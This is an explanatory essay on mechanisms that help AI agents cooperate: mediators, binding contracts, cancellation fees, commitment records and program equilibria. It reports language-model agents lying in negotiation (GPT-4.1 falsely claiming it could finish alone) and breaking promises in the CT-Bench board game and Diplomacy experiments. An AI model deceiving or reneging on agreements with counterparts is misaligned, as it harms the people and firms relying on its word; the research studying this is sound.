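A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one agent acting alone. In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents can all gain by changing their strategies together. The original Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain if they switched to cooperating, and in every other outcome at least one agent would gain by defecting alone.

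A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium of the game with the mediator added. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is a strong mediated equilibrium for both agents to delegate, because an agent that stops delegating while the other continues gets 1 instead of 2, and no outcome gives both agents more than 2.

Tennenholtz reports that every balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. A game is symmetric if payoffs depend on what agents do and not on which agent does it. It is balanced if the total payoff can be divided so that no group could secure more for its members by acting separately.

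Without balance, a mediator may still be able to resist groups of up to *k* agents. In a symmetric game with *n* agents, it can always do so, again with the highest total payoff, if *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*) divides *n*. A mediator can therefore resist pairs if the number of agents is even, and groups of up to three if the number is a multiple of six. For other numbers of agents, such an equilibrium may not exist. Because 1! divides every whole number, a mediator in a symmetric game can always achieve the highest total payoff if agents only deviate alone.

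Agents that differ in size or needs are harder to satisfy. Davis and colleagues studied two jobs of different sizes on two machines whose delays grow in proportion to their load. Even with the best mediator, the total delay weighted by job size can be about 21% above the minimum. When delays depend on load in more complicated ways, mediators guarantee no better worst case than the best Nash equilibrium without a mediator.

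A mediator's power also depends on what it can observe, and *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, classifies mediators on that basis. In work by Tewolde and colleagues, language models design mediators that observe only how many agents have delegated and must take the same action for each of those agents.

### Training a mediator

A designer can write a plan by hand for a game with four outcomes, but not for one with many agents and steps. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a neural network as the mediator while the agents were also learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. Each agent learned only from its own rewards, and delegating to the mediator was one of its possible actions.

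The simplest version of the mediator maximized the total expected reward of the agents that delegated. For a group C, its objective was

max Σ V_j(C), summed over every agent j in C,

where V_j(C) is the reward agent j can expect from that point on if the agents in C delegate. But a high total does not mean that every agent wants to contribute to it, so Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints.

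- **Incentive compatibility:** an agent in the group must expect at least as much as it would get by leaving, so V_i(C) ≥ V_i(C without i).
- **Encouragement:** an agent outside the group must not expect more than it would get by joining, so V_i(C with i) ≥ V_i(C).

Both constraints apply on average over the groups that might form, because agents decide before they know who else will delegate. The mediator meets the first by treating its members well and the second by making its members cooperate less when the group is incomplete. In training, each constraint has a weight λ that grows while the mediator violates it. When the mediator acts for agent i, it maximizes

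(rewards of all agents in the group) + λ_i × (reward of agent i) − (λ-weighted rewards of agents outside).

An agent with a reason to leave therefore counts for more, and the rewards of free-riders count against the plan.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simple version was enough. Without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate almost always when both agents delegated and almost never when only one did.

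Free-riding becomes a problem with three agents. Suppose each can contribute 1 to a common pot, which doubles in value and is then split equally among all three. If all contribute, each gains 1. If only two contribute, each of them gains 1/3 and the third gains 4/3. A mediator that maximizes its members' total will contribute on behalf of any two agents that delegate, so the third does better by staying out.

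The mediator can fix this by contributing only 75% of the time when two agents delegate. The third agent then gains 4/3 × 0.75 = 1 by staying out, the same as it would by joining. The network came close to this on its own, contributing 77% of the time. The table shows the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, in games with different numbers of agents.

| Agents | No mediator | Without constraints | With constraints |
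|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With ten agents, 16% delegated to the mediator without constraints and 96% to the mediator with constraints. The pot still just doubled, so a group gained by contributing only if it had more than five members. Free-riding may have kept the group from growing that large.

The length of the commitment mattered as much as the constraints. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 today and raises it by 2 tomorrow. An agent that can decide each day will refuse to delegate today, but one that must decide for both days at once will accept. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in a ten-round version of the common-pot game. With three agents deciding every round, the average reward was 0.145 without constraints and 0.478 with them. When they decided once for all ten rounds, it rose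 to 0.963 without constraints and 0.986 with them. With ten agents and a single decision, the average was about 0.79 with or without constraints.

Another game shows that an agent may not delegate if the mediator asks too much of it. The second agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma has an extra option to sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and the second 0. This is the highest total in the game, so the mediator without constraints usually chose it when both agents delegated. The second agent could get 1 from mutual defection, so it almost never delegated. With constraints, the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both agents almost always delegated.

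That plan gives the first agent about 3.2 on average and the second about 1.2. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because each agent gets at least what it would get on its own, but nearly all the gain goes to one agent. They also tested only simple games, and they did not train the mediator to resist groups of agents, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

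### A mediator that makes no threats

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone delegator loses nothing when the mediator carries out its threat to defect, since defecting is the delegator's best move anyway. In other games, carrying out the threat may hurt the agents that delegated. McAleer and colleagues give the example of a restaurant booking platform. If one diner refuses to delegate, a mediator that relies on punishment sends all the others to that diner's restaurant, where most of them may not get a table.

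The proposed alternative, the Pareto mediator, asks each agent which action it would take on its own and whether the mediator may change it. The mediator calculates what every agent would get from those actions. It then chooses actions for the delegating agents that maximize their combined reward without leaving any of them worse off than under the original actions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents submit "defect" and delegate. They would get 1 each, so the mediator switches both to cooperation, which gives them 2 each. If A had submitted "cooperate" and B "defect", B would get 3, more than in any other outcome, so the mediator would change nothing.

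With two agents, delegating an action to the Pareto mediator is never worse than taking it directly. If the other agent doesn't delegate, nothing changes, and if it does, the mediator ensures that neither is worse off. McAleer and colleagues also prove that any pure equilibrium (one without random choices) in which both delegate has at least as high a total payoff as any pure equilibrium of the original game. Neither guarantee holds for three or more agents, where not delegating can be the weakly dominant choice because the mediator does nothing to deter free-riders.

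The Pareto mediator still did well in simulations. In a game in which two learning agents had to balance eating apples against cleaning a river, the agents always learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator and never to the punishing one. When one agent tried delegating to the punishing mediator, the other usually had not, and both got low rewards. An equilibrium in which everyone delegates is of little use if such losses keep agents from learning to reach it.

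### How much control the agents give up

An agent that delegates no longer controls its own action, and neither does its owner. The usual reply is that delegation is voluntary and the mediator's plan is public. That reply is convincing in the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, where the plan fits in one sentence and an agent that refuses to delegate can still get the payoff of 1 it would get without a mediator.

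The freedom to refuse can also protect agents from a mediator's mistakes. McAleer and colleagues simulated diners choosing among 300 restaurants, with a mediator that estimated their tastes from Yelp reviews. When the estimates were accurate, the Pareto mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a restaurant. The mediator did much better than the planner when diners also had strong private tastes that the estimates missed, as the planner often sent people to restaurants they disliked.

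But a mediator that punishes agents for refusing to delegate can leave them worse off than if there were no mediator, which makes delegation voluntary only in a weak sense. The constraints in the 2023 study have a milder version of this effect. Ivanov and colleagues stress that the mediator does not punish outsiders, and that its members only cooperate less often when the group is incomplete. Either way, an agent has much the same reason to delegate, because staying out lowers its payoff.

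A public plan also helps only if agents can understand it. Anyone can check a rule such as "cooperate if both delegate", but reading the weights of a neural network does not tell an agent how the network will act. The agent would have to rely on tests or past results. The mediator's constraints also apply only on average, so even when the mediator meets them, an agent may still lose by delegating in a particular group.

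Agents also face a trade-off between control and payoff. Even with the constraints in place, three agents that could withdraw every round earned about half as much as three that delegated for all ten rounds. A firm that wants to be able to recall its agent at any time may get much less cooperation.

Giving the mediator a smaller task can reduce the loss of control. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one that decides only which agent moves first. In one of their examples, two agents want to do an activity together but prefer different ones. The agent that moves first gets its favourite and a payoff of 2, while the other follows and gets 1. Taking turns would equalize their totals. In longer games with a known end, however, the last leader has no reason to be considerate, so earlier leaders may stop cooperating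 too. The mediator takes past rewards into account when choosing a leader and can let considerate leaders lead again, which produced fairer results than the alternatives tested. The agents still choose their own actions, but they cannot opt out of the mediator's choice of leader.

All these designs assume that the mediator follows its plan. If everyone delegates, a dishonest or compromised mediator controls every agent's action, whereas a corrupt institution could only misdirect payments. Ivanov and colleagues ran their mediator centrally so that agents could not falsely claim to have delegated, and noted that cryptography might prevent such claims instead.

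*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on an altruistic third party at all, because it may become ineffective when individual and collective interests clash sharply. In the paper's design, each agent proposes its own next action, and the proposals become binding only if every agent accepts the whole set. These agents earned more than agents with a trained mediator. But the simulated environment enforced the accepted plans, which somebody would have to do in a real market.

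## The case for contracts the agents write themselves

Agents can also use their own money to change one another's incentives, without relying on an institution's budget or giving a mediator control. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic model. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract, which any other agent can veto. If none does, the contract binds them all, but each still chooses its own actions. The contract's payments are zero-sum, so whatever one agent pays, the others receive.

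### A payment from the defector to its victim

In their example, two agents that cooperate get −1 each and two that defect get −2 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and its partner gets −3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the agents sign a contract under which a defector pays its partner 1.5. The table lists agent A's payoff first.

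| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A now gets −1.5 by defecting, which is worse than the −1 it gets by cooperating. If B defects, A gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 by cooperating, which is better than the −2 it gets by defecting, since the two payments cancel out when both defect. Cooperating is therefore better for A whatever B does. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect, because 1 is what an agent gains by defecting.

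This payment goes to the injured agent, like the compensation in Han and colleagues' bilateral deals, and neither agent pays when both comply. The model also assumes that a defector pays what it owes.

### Why the proposer wants the best outcome

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that adding a contract stage of this kind makes every subgame-perfect equilibrium socially optimal, meaning the agents' total reward is as high as it can be. The theorem covers games with many steps, in which each action can change what the agents face next.

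The proof works backwards from the veto. An agent that vetoes gets what it would earn with no contract, so it will not accept less than that. The proposer can therefore earn at most the highest possible total minus what the others would earn without a contract.

The proposer can get as close to that amount as it likes. It offers a contract that prescribes the behaviour with the highest total and sets a penalty for deviating that is larger than any possible gain from doing so. The remaining payments leave each of the other agents very slightly better off than with no contract, so they accept and comply. An outcome with a lower total cannot be an equilibrium, because the proposer could earn more by offering this contract instead.

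In the example, the agents' payoffs total −4 without a contract and −2 if both cooperate, so a contract can gain them 2. The 1.5 contract splits that gain equally, but a selfish proposer, A, would do better by adding a clause under which B pays it 0.99 whatever happens. B then gets −1.99, which is still better than the −2 it gets without a contract, while A gets −0.01 and keeps almost the whole gain. This outcome is still optimal under the theorem, because optimality there depends only on the total payoff.

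Tewolde and colleagues found an equilibrium in their games in which everyone rejects the contract. That equilibrium does not arise here, because the agents do not all sign at once. With one proposer and one responder, the responder's answer decides whether the contract takes effect, and the responder has no reason to reject an offer that leaves it better off.

### What the theorem needs

The proof requires full observation, so that payments can depend on everything the agents do, and a rich enough set of contracts. If the rules capped payments at 0.5 in the example, a defector that met a cooperator would still get −0.5 instead of −1, and both agents would defect as before. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024), adds that richer sets of contracts lead to higher totals even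 when agents see only part of the situation.

The guarantee requires that only one agent make proposals. That agent has a reason to seek the best outcome because it collects every increase in the total. With a second proposer, neither agent can count on collecting every increase, and Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the guarantee fails. This is a serious limit in an open market, where any agent can make an offer.

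Rich contracts are also hard to write, because they may have to specify a transfer for every action in every situation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that agents instead agree once, before play, to share a fixed proportion of their future rewards. If each delivery firm in the original dilemma gave the other more than a third of its earnings, each would do better by cooperating, whatever the other did.

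### Training agents to sign

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on reinforcement-learning agents in five games, with groups of two, four and eight. Two of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, involve a single move. The other three unfold over time. In Harvest, agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly if the agents strip an area bare. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. The last simulates merging traffic.

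Contracts generally raised the group's total reward above what selfish agents earned without them. The exceptions were Harvest with two agents, the public goods game, and the larger versions of Cleanup when the agents used the plain training method. Learning about contracts is hard because an agent cannot judge an offer until it knows how everyone will behave under it. A second training method eased this problem by letting agents practise under many contracts before they learned which ones to propose and accept.

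The researchers fixed the form of the contract for each game, and these agents bargained only over a number in it, such as the size of a payment. Language models can negotiate the terms themselves.

### A board game with promises

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, CT-Bench, to test what language models do with this freedom. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal are green. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips.

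A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left, or nothing if it fails. The shortest route takes six moves, which leaves 10 of the 16 chips, so the highest score without side payments is 70 each, or 140 together. Wyse and colleagues report joint reward as a fraction of 140.

In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips immediately. They can only promise to supply chips for some of each other's later moves, and either can later refuse. Refusing saves a chip worth 5 points. A player that no longer needs its partner loses nothing by refusing, for example when it controls both squares next to the goal and has already secured its own route.

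The 80 boards come in three kinds. On 20 of them, both players can finish alone. On another 20, neither can finish without two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help. Before anyone moves, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- **A code-like contract** lists particular squares and who will pay for each. The program that runs the game transfers the chip automatically when the player enters the square. A player that cannot supply a chip it owes scores zero.
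- **A natural-language contract** covers the same kind of deal but consists of the negotiation itself. Before each move, a separate language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- **A points contract** commits a player that reaches the goal to give its partner up to 20 points.

In one negotiation, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played on a board that neither could finish alone. Red's first offer would have given Blue a red chip for a blue square. Blue pointed out the mistake, falsely claimed that it could finish without help, and asked for a green chip as well. They agreed that Blue would supply the chips for three blue squares on Red's route, and Red would supply the chips for two red squares and the green goal square on Blue's. Blue's false claim won it a chip worth 5 points.

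### Which models the contracts helped

Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself, and told them to care only about their own scores. The code-like contract raised average joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89. The points contract barely changed it, at 0.78, and the natural-language contract lowered it slightly, to 0.75. The table shows the results for each model with no contract and with the code-like one.

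| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint reward without a contract | Joint reward with a code-like contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Nearly all the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. Haiku and Maverick mostly kept their promises and had little room to improve. Scout is harder to explain because it broke more than half its promises but still did fairly well without a contract.

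Contracts mattered less when the players could swap chips immediately. In that version of the game, the code-like contract raised joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. This suggests that it mainly protects a player that gives up chips now and depends on its partner later.

Contracts also helped in games between different models. On boards where each player needed the other, Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 and kept only 6 of its 102 promises. It averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a code-like contract, they averaged 65.2 and 48.5, so even the model that had broken most of its promises scored higher.

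Haiku, by contrast, kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 moved first, the pair averaged a combined 130 points without a contract and 120 with one. A binding contract is useful protection against an unreliable partner, but it can slightly lower the combined score when the partner would have kept its promises anyway.

All six models date from 2025, and most played each board only once under each type of contract. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the ranking of the contract types stayed the same. Stronger models might misread fewer boards and draft better terms, which would make the type of contract matter less.

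### How a contract in plain words did harm

On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code-like contract, and 46% with a natural-language one.

The natural-language contracts were as generous as the other kind. Both covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each player. Each player needed two chips from its partner, so a typical contract did not cover all the chips they needed, and the players had to make further promises for the rest.

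Players with a code-like contract usually tried to arrange what it left out. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, while players with a natural-language contract proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When a model declined to trade, it justified this in its reasoning by citing the existing contract 94% of the time if the contract was in natural language, and 74% of the time if it was code-like. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that did not cover everything they needed.

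Gaps are easier to see in a code-like contract, where a player can compare the list of squares with its route, than in a friendly conversation that ends in agreement. Firms whose agents bargain in ordinary language should therefore have the agents write out the final terms as a list and check that the list is enough.

### Who gains when one side is stronger

On boards where only Blue needed help, the code-like contract raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. Red was in the stronger position and opened the negotiation, so the theory of formal contracts predicts that Red would take almost the whole gain. Instead, 49% of the code-like contracts on these boards gave each side the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models missed better deals, which they could have found only by considering the contract and a new route together.

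The models bargained harder over points. The player that opened the negotiation got about 60% of the points on offer, even on boards where neither side was stronger. On the unequal boards, 39% of points contracts gave points to only one player. In one game, Red demanded 20 points for its help and accepted 18, giving nothing in return. Blue still benefited, because it would otherwise have scored zero.

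Red also did better when it knew how much Blue needed it. In tests with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points on the unequal boards when the players could see each other's position and chips, but only 5.1 when they could not.

Contracts seldom made both players better off than if they had ignored each other. On the unequal boards, both players gained in 6% of cases with the code-like contract, 10% with the points contract, and none without a contract. A firm in Red's position would have little reason to let its agent sign most of these deals, although the agents usually signed.

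### The model that reads the contract

In CT-Bench, the players write their own terms but rely on a third party to apply them. For the code-like and points contracts, a judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the conversation into a structured record, which both players must approve before it takes effect. The game then enforces the record without further judgement. Under a natural-language contract, the judge must interpret the agreement at every move, which gives it much more influence.

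The judge rarely approved a move it should not have. Wyse and colleagues found 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, and in all three the judge had confused a square with a nearby one. That count excludes moves the judge wrongly refused to cover, which could also stop a player from finishing.

The judge's task was easy. Each dispute concerned one square on a small board, and the judge could read what both players had said. Players could not bribe it, and none tried to plant instructions in the text it read.

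### Cancelling for a fee

Software agents made contracts long before language models existed. In the contract net, a protocol that Reid Smith published in 1980, an agent with a task announces it, other agents bid, and the winner does the work. Sandholm and Lesser note in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001) that the agent that announced the task could cancel at any time without paying, even if the other had already done part of the job. This worked because the agents were not self-interested. Designers of systems for self-interested agents usually made contracts impossible to cancel.

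Sandholm and Lesser propose a middle way, which they first described in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*. The contract sets a fee for each side, and either side can cancel by paying its fee to the other. The higher the fee, the firmer the commitment.

Suppose A needs a delivery and B can make it. A may later find another carrier, whose price is equally likely to be 4 or 16. B may later find another customer, who is equally likely to offer 5 or 17. If neither could leave the contract, A would pay no more than 10, its average alternative, and B would accept no less than 11, so they could not agree on a price.

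Now suppose they agree on a price of 10 and a cancellation fee of 1, and A decides first whether to cancel. If A finds another carrier for 4, it cancels and spends 5 in total. If the other carrier wants 16, A keeps the contract, but B will cancel if its other customer offers 17. The option to cancel makes a deal possible because it lowers A's average cost from 10 to 8.75 and raises B's average income from 11 to 12.5.

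The size of the fee matters because each side would rather the other cancelled. At a fee of 3, A would spend 7 by cancelling after it finds the cheap carrier. If A waits, B has an even chance of cancelling and paying A the fee, so waiting costs A only 5.5 on average. A therefore waits, and if B has only the offer of 5, the contract survives even though cancelling it would have raised the pair's combined payoff by 1. Sandholm and Lesser show that fees can still benefit both sides when the agents delay strategically.

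Alternatively, the contract could list every event that should change its terms. The list can quickly become too long, and an agent may lie about an event that only it can observe. A cancellation fee avoids both problems, since A only has to pay the fee and does not have to prove that it found a cheaper carrier.

### Pacts that nobody enforces

A fee doesn't help if the other side can refuse to pay it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, studied what happens when agents have to enforce their own agreements. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They all move at the same time, and their armies often need another player's support to succeed. Players may promise anything before a move and then do something else.

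The agents could sign two kinds of bilateral agreement, each lasting one turn. A peace pact barred each player from attacking the other's territory. A joint plan specified every move that both would make. An agent chose among possible plans by simulating the next turn many times and looking for one that balanced the two sides' gains over having no deal.

When the program forced agents to keep their agreements, those that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. Peace pacts gave a smaller advantage, of up to 56%. But when agents could break their agreements, honest ones were easy to exploit. An agent that signed pacts and then chose its best move, assuming its partner would comply, won two to three times as often as agents that always complied.

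Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One kind of agent refused to deal with a cheat for the rest of the game. The other punished the cheat by choosing moves that maximized

(its own chance of winning) − (the cheat's chance of winning).

Refusing to deal with cheats greatly reduced the advantage of cheating. Punishing them worked even better, and when most players did so, cheats won less often than other players.

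The researchers then tuned a more patient cheat to play against six punishers. It kept its agreements until it had a lot to gain from a breach and its opponents were too weak to retaliate effectively. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements, and its breaches usually came late in the game. With peace pacts, its first breach came on average at turn 82, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won only 1.7% more often than the punishers with peace pacts and 1.0% more often with joint plans.

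This is good evidence that agents can keep one another honest without a court. But the game met both conditions for repeated dealing to work, since everyone could see every move and the same seven players interacted for dozens of turns.

Punishing others also lowers an agent's own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that agents might learn to stop punishing, or to start cheating, so honesty was not completely stable. They suggest that reputation systems or something like a judiciary might also be needed.

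### Keeping track of what each agent owes

An agent that makes many agreements must know which of them are still in force. In 1999 the computer scientist Munindar Singh described a commitment as something one agent owes another, which the agents can create, fulfil, cancel or transfer to someone else. Researchers still use this account, which lets a program check the state of a commitment without knowing how either agent reasons.

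*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham et al., 2026) applies this idea to teams of language-model agents. When one agent delegates a task to another, it opens a record that names the two parties, the desired result, the condition for starting work and the test for completion. The record also sets limits on time, budget and permissions. The parties can negotiate these terms, and both must agree to any later change. Each record is in one of nine states.

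| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Requested | The delegating agent has proposed terms, and the other owes nothing yet |
| Agreed | The other agent has accepted, and the commitment binds it |
| Detached | The condition for starting work now holds |
| Executing | The agent has started work and reported progress |
| Discharged | The delegating agent has checked the result against the agreed test |
| Violated | The delegating agent has confirmed a missed result or a broken limit |
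| Cancelled | The delegating agent has ended the commitment before it was fulfilled |
| Released | The delegating agent has freed the other from its duty without recording a violation |
| Expired | The deadline passed before the parties resolved the commitment |

No central coordinator keeps these records, and each agent sees only the commitments it is party to. The agent that delegated a task must monitor it and respond if something goes wrong. If one agent delegates a task to a second, the second may delegate part of it to a third, but it still owes the first the whole result. If the third agent fails, the second closes the record of that commitment and looks for a replacement, and agents elsewhere in the team can carry on working.

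Nguyen and colleagues tested the design with teams of 16 agents on office-style tasks, dividing the tools so that no agent could finish a task alone. On the Claw-Eval benchmark, teams using the design scored 72.8 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, against 66.5 for the best of ten other ways to organize a team. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3. The second-best method with both models was AgentVerse, which assigns roles to the agents in advance.

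AgentVerse's agents noticed problems almost as reliably as agents with commitment records, but were worse at solving them. They reported 96% of failures and changed course after 96%, but only 41% of those changes fixed or got round the problem. The agents with commitment records reported every failure and changed course after 99%, and 67% of their changes worked.

The GPT-5.4 teams' score fell from 72.8 to 60.4 when the delegating agent had no explicit duty to monitor and step in, and to 50.4 when the other agent had no explicit duty to deliver. Removing the nine states lowered it to 56.6. Removing the standard messages that agents use to propose, report on and revise commitments lowered it the most, to 46.7.

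These agents all shared a goal, so the experiment shows that good records prevent confusion but doesn't show that they prevent cheating. The agent that delegates a task also decides whether the result passes the test. If it owed payment on completion, it could save money by rejecting good work, and the other agent would have no one to appeal to. There is also no penalty when a commitment is marked as violated.

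## The case for commitments without a trusted third party

A central coordinator can make agents keep their promises, but they must then trust the coordinator. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) criticize research on cooperative AI for often assuming an honest coordinator. Several of them work for Flashbots or the Ethereum Foundation, which develop technology for the Ethereum blockchain, so they have a stake in decentralized commitments, but their examples are still worth taking seriously.

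### How coordinators cheat and how agents cheat them

An agent can gain by bribing a coordinator. Suppose a coordinator tells two cars at a junction which of them should stop. The car that stops gets 2. The other usually goes fast and gets 7, but the coordinator sometimes tells it to go cautiously, and then it gets 6. Each car goes first half the time and averages about 4.3. If one owner pays the coordinator 2 each time to send that car through fast, the owner is left with 5, which is more than the average without bribes. The other car then gets 2 every time, but because the signals are meant to be random, a short run of 2s doesn't prove bribery. A coordinator that took bribes only occasionally would be very hard to catch.

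Coordinators can also profit from what they see. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 6, the winner should pay 6, but an auctioneer that has seen both can invent a bid of 9 and charge the winner 9. In other schemes, agents keep their internal settings private by entrusting them to a coordinator, which could leak them or take a bribe to misreport them.

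Agents can deceive the coordinator too, since a program can easily operate under many names. In one of the cases above, Han's institution paid each agent 0.8 for joining, so a firm that registered 100 fake agents could collect 80.

A coordinator that cheats risks its reputation, but Sun and colleagues doubt that this risk is enough to deter cheating. They cite the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions.

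### Repeated play

The simplest alternative to a trusted third party is for agents to punish breaches in later dealings. As shown earlier, the delivery firms' agents can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect for good after a breach, if the chance of another round, δ, is at least one half. The more an agent can gain by defecting, the higher δ must be. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, it would gain 3 at once and lose 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds, δ/(1 − δ), would then have to be at least 3 to offset the gain, so δ would have to be at least three quarters.

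The agents must also not know which round will be their last. If they did, both would defect in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Fake identities weaken repeated play as much as they weaken a coordinator, because an agent that cheats can come back under a new name. Agents that meet only once need some other way to make a promise conditional.

### Programs that read each other

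Computer programs can do something people cannot, which is to show each other exactly how they will decide. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a game in which each owner submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses an action. Both owners can submit this one:

- If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

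Two copies of this program cooperate, and each owner gets 2. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the first owner gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The agents play only once, and nobody pays a fine.

Tennenholtz proves that the same idea works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can, which is 1 in the delivery firms' game. Program equilibria can produce any combination of payoffs that the agents could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each agent gets at least its minimax payoff. Results of this kind are called folk theorems.

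Readable code can make a deal enforceable even when it is unfair, as in the earlier deal where A cooperated only 60% of the time and kept nearly all the gain.

The agents must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. Tennenholtz assumes a shared computer that executes both programs, and acknowledges that one may view this computer as a mediator. It needs much less discretion than the mediators described earlier, but the equilibrium would no longer hold if its operator could secretly swap one program for another.

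### Making the programs less fragile

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a version written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other. Even an extra space in one copy could cause them to defect.

One repair is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will cooperate with each other. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. If X has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so X will be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X. X therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate. The 2016 paper extends the result to programs with limited computing power.

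*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that the various proof-based programs cooperate with one another even though their designs differ. But proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice.

Running a program is easier than proving something about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating anything. The program that ran that simulation copies this, as does each earlier program in the chain, so both original programs cooperate. With ε = 0.05, a chain contains 20 programs on average.

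An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, averaging 1 + 2ε. If ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The condition is the same as in repeated play, with 1 − ε as the chance of another round. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move.

With three agents, if each program simulates both of the others and ε = 0.05, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the expected total grows without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many layers of simulation to run, and each layer receives a shorter list, so all the simulations stop together. A program cannot tell from its list whether it is the real one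 or a simulation, so it cannot cooperate when simulated and defect in the real interaction.

With a shared list, these programs can support any feasible payoffs that give every agent more than its minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove that without the list, simulation cannot support all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

Leskelä doubts that readable code will help much if advanced AI systems remain as opaque as today's neural networks. Even a system that rebuilt itself to be transparent could have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. An agent could get around this opacity by handing a single decision to a short program that others can read. The agent's own reasoning can stay hidden, as long as it cannot override the program.

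### Commitments that refer to each other

Conditional promises can contradict each other or fail to determine what happens. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to match the other's action, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting.

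*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids these circles by having each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the action that results from it. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive.

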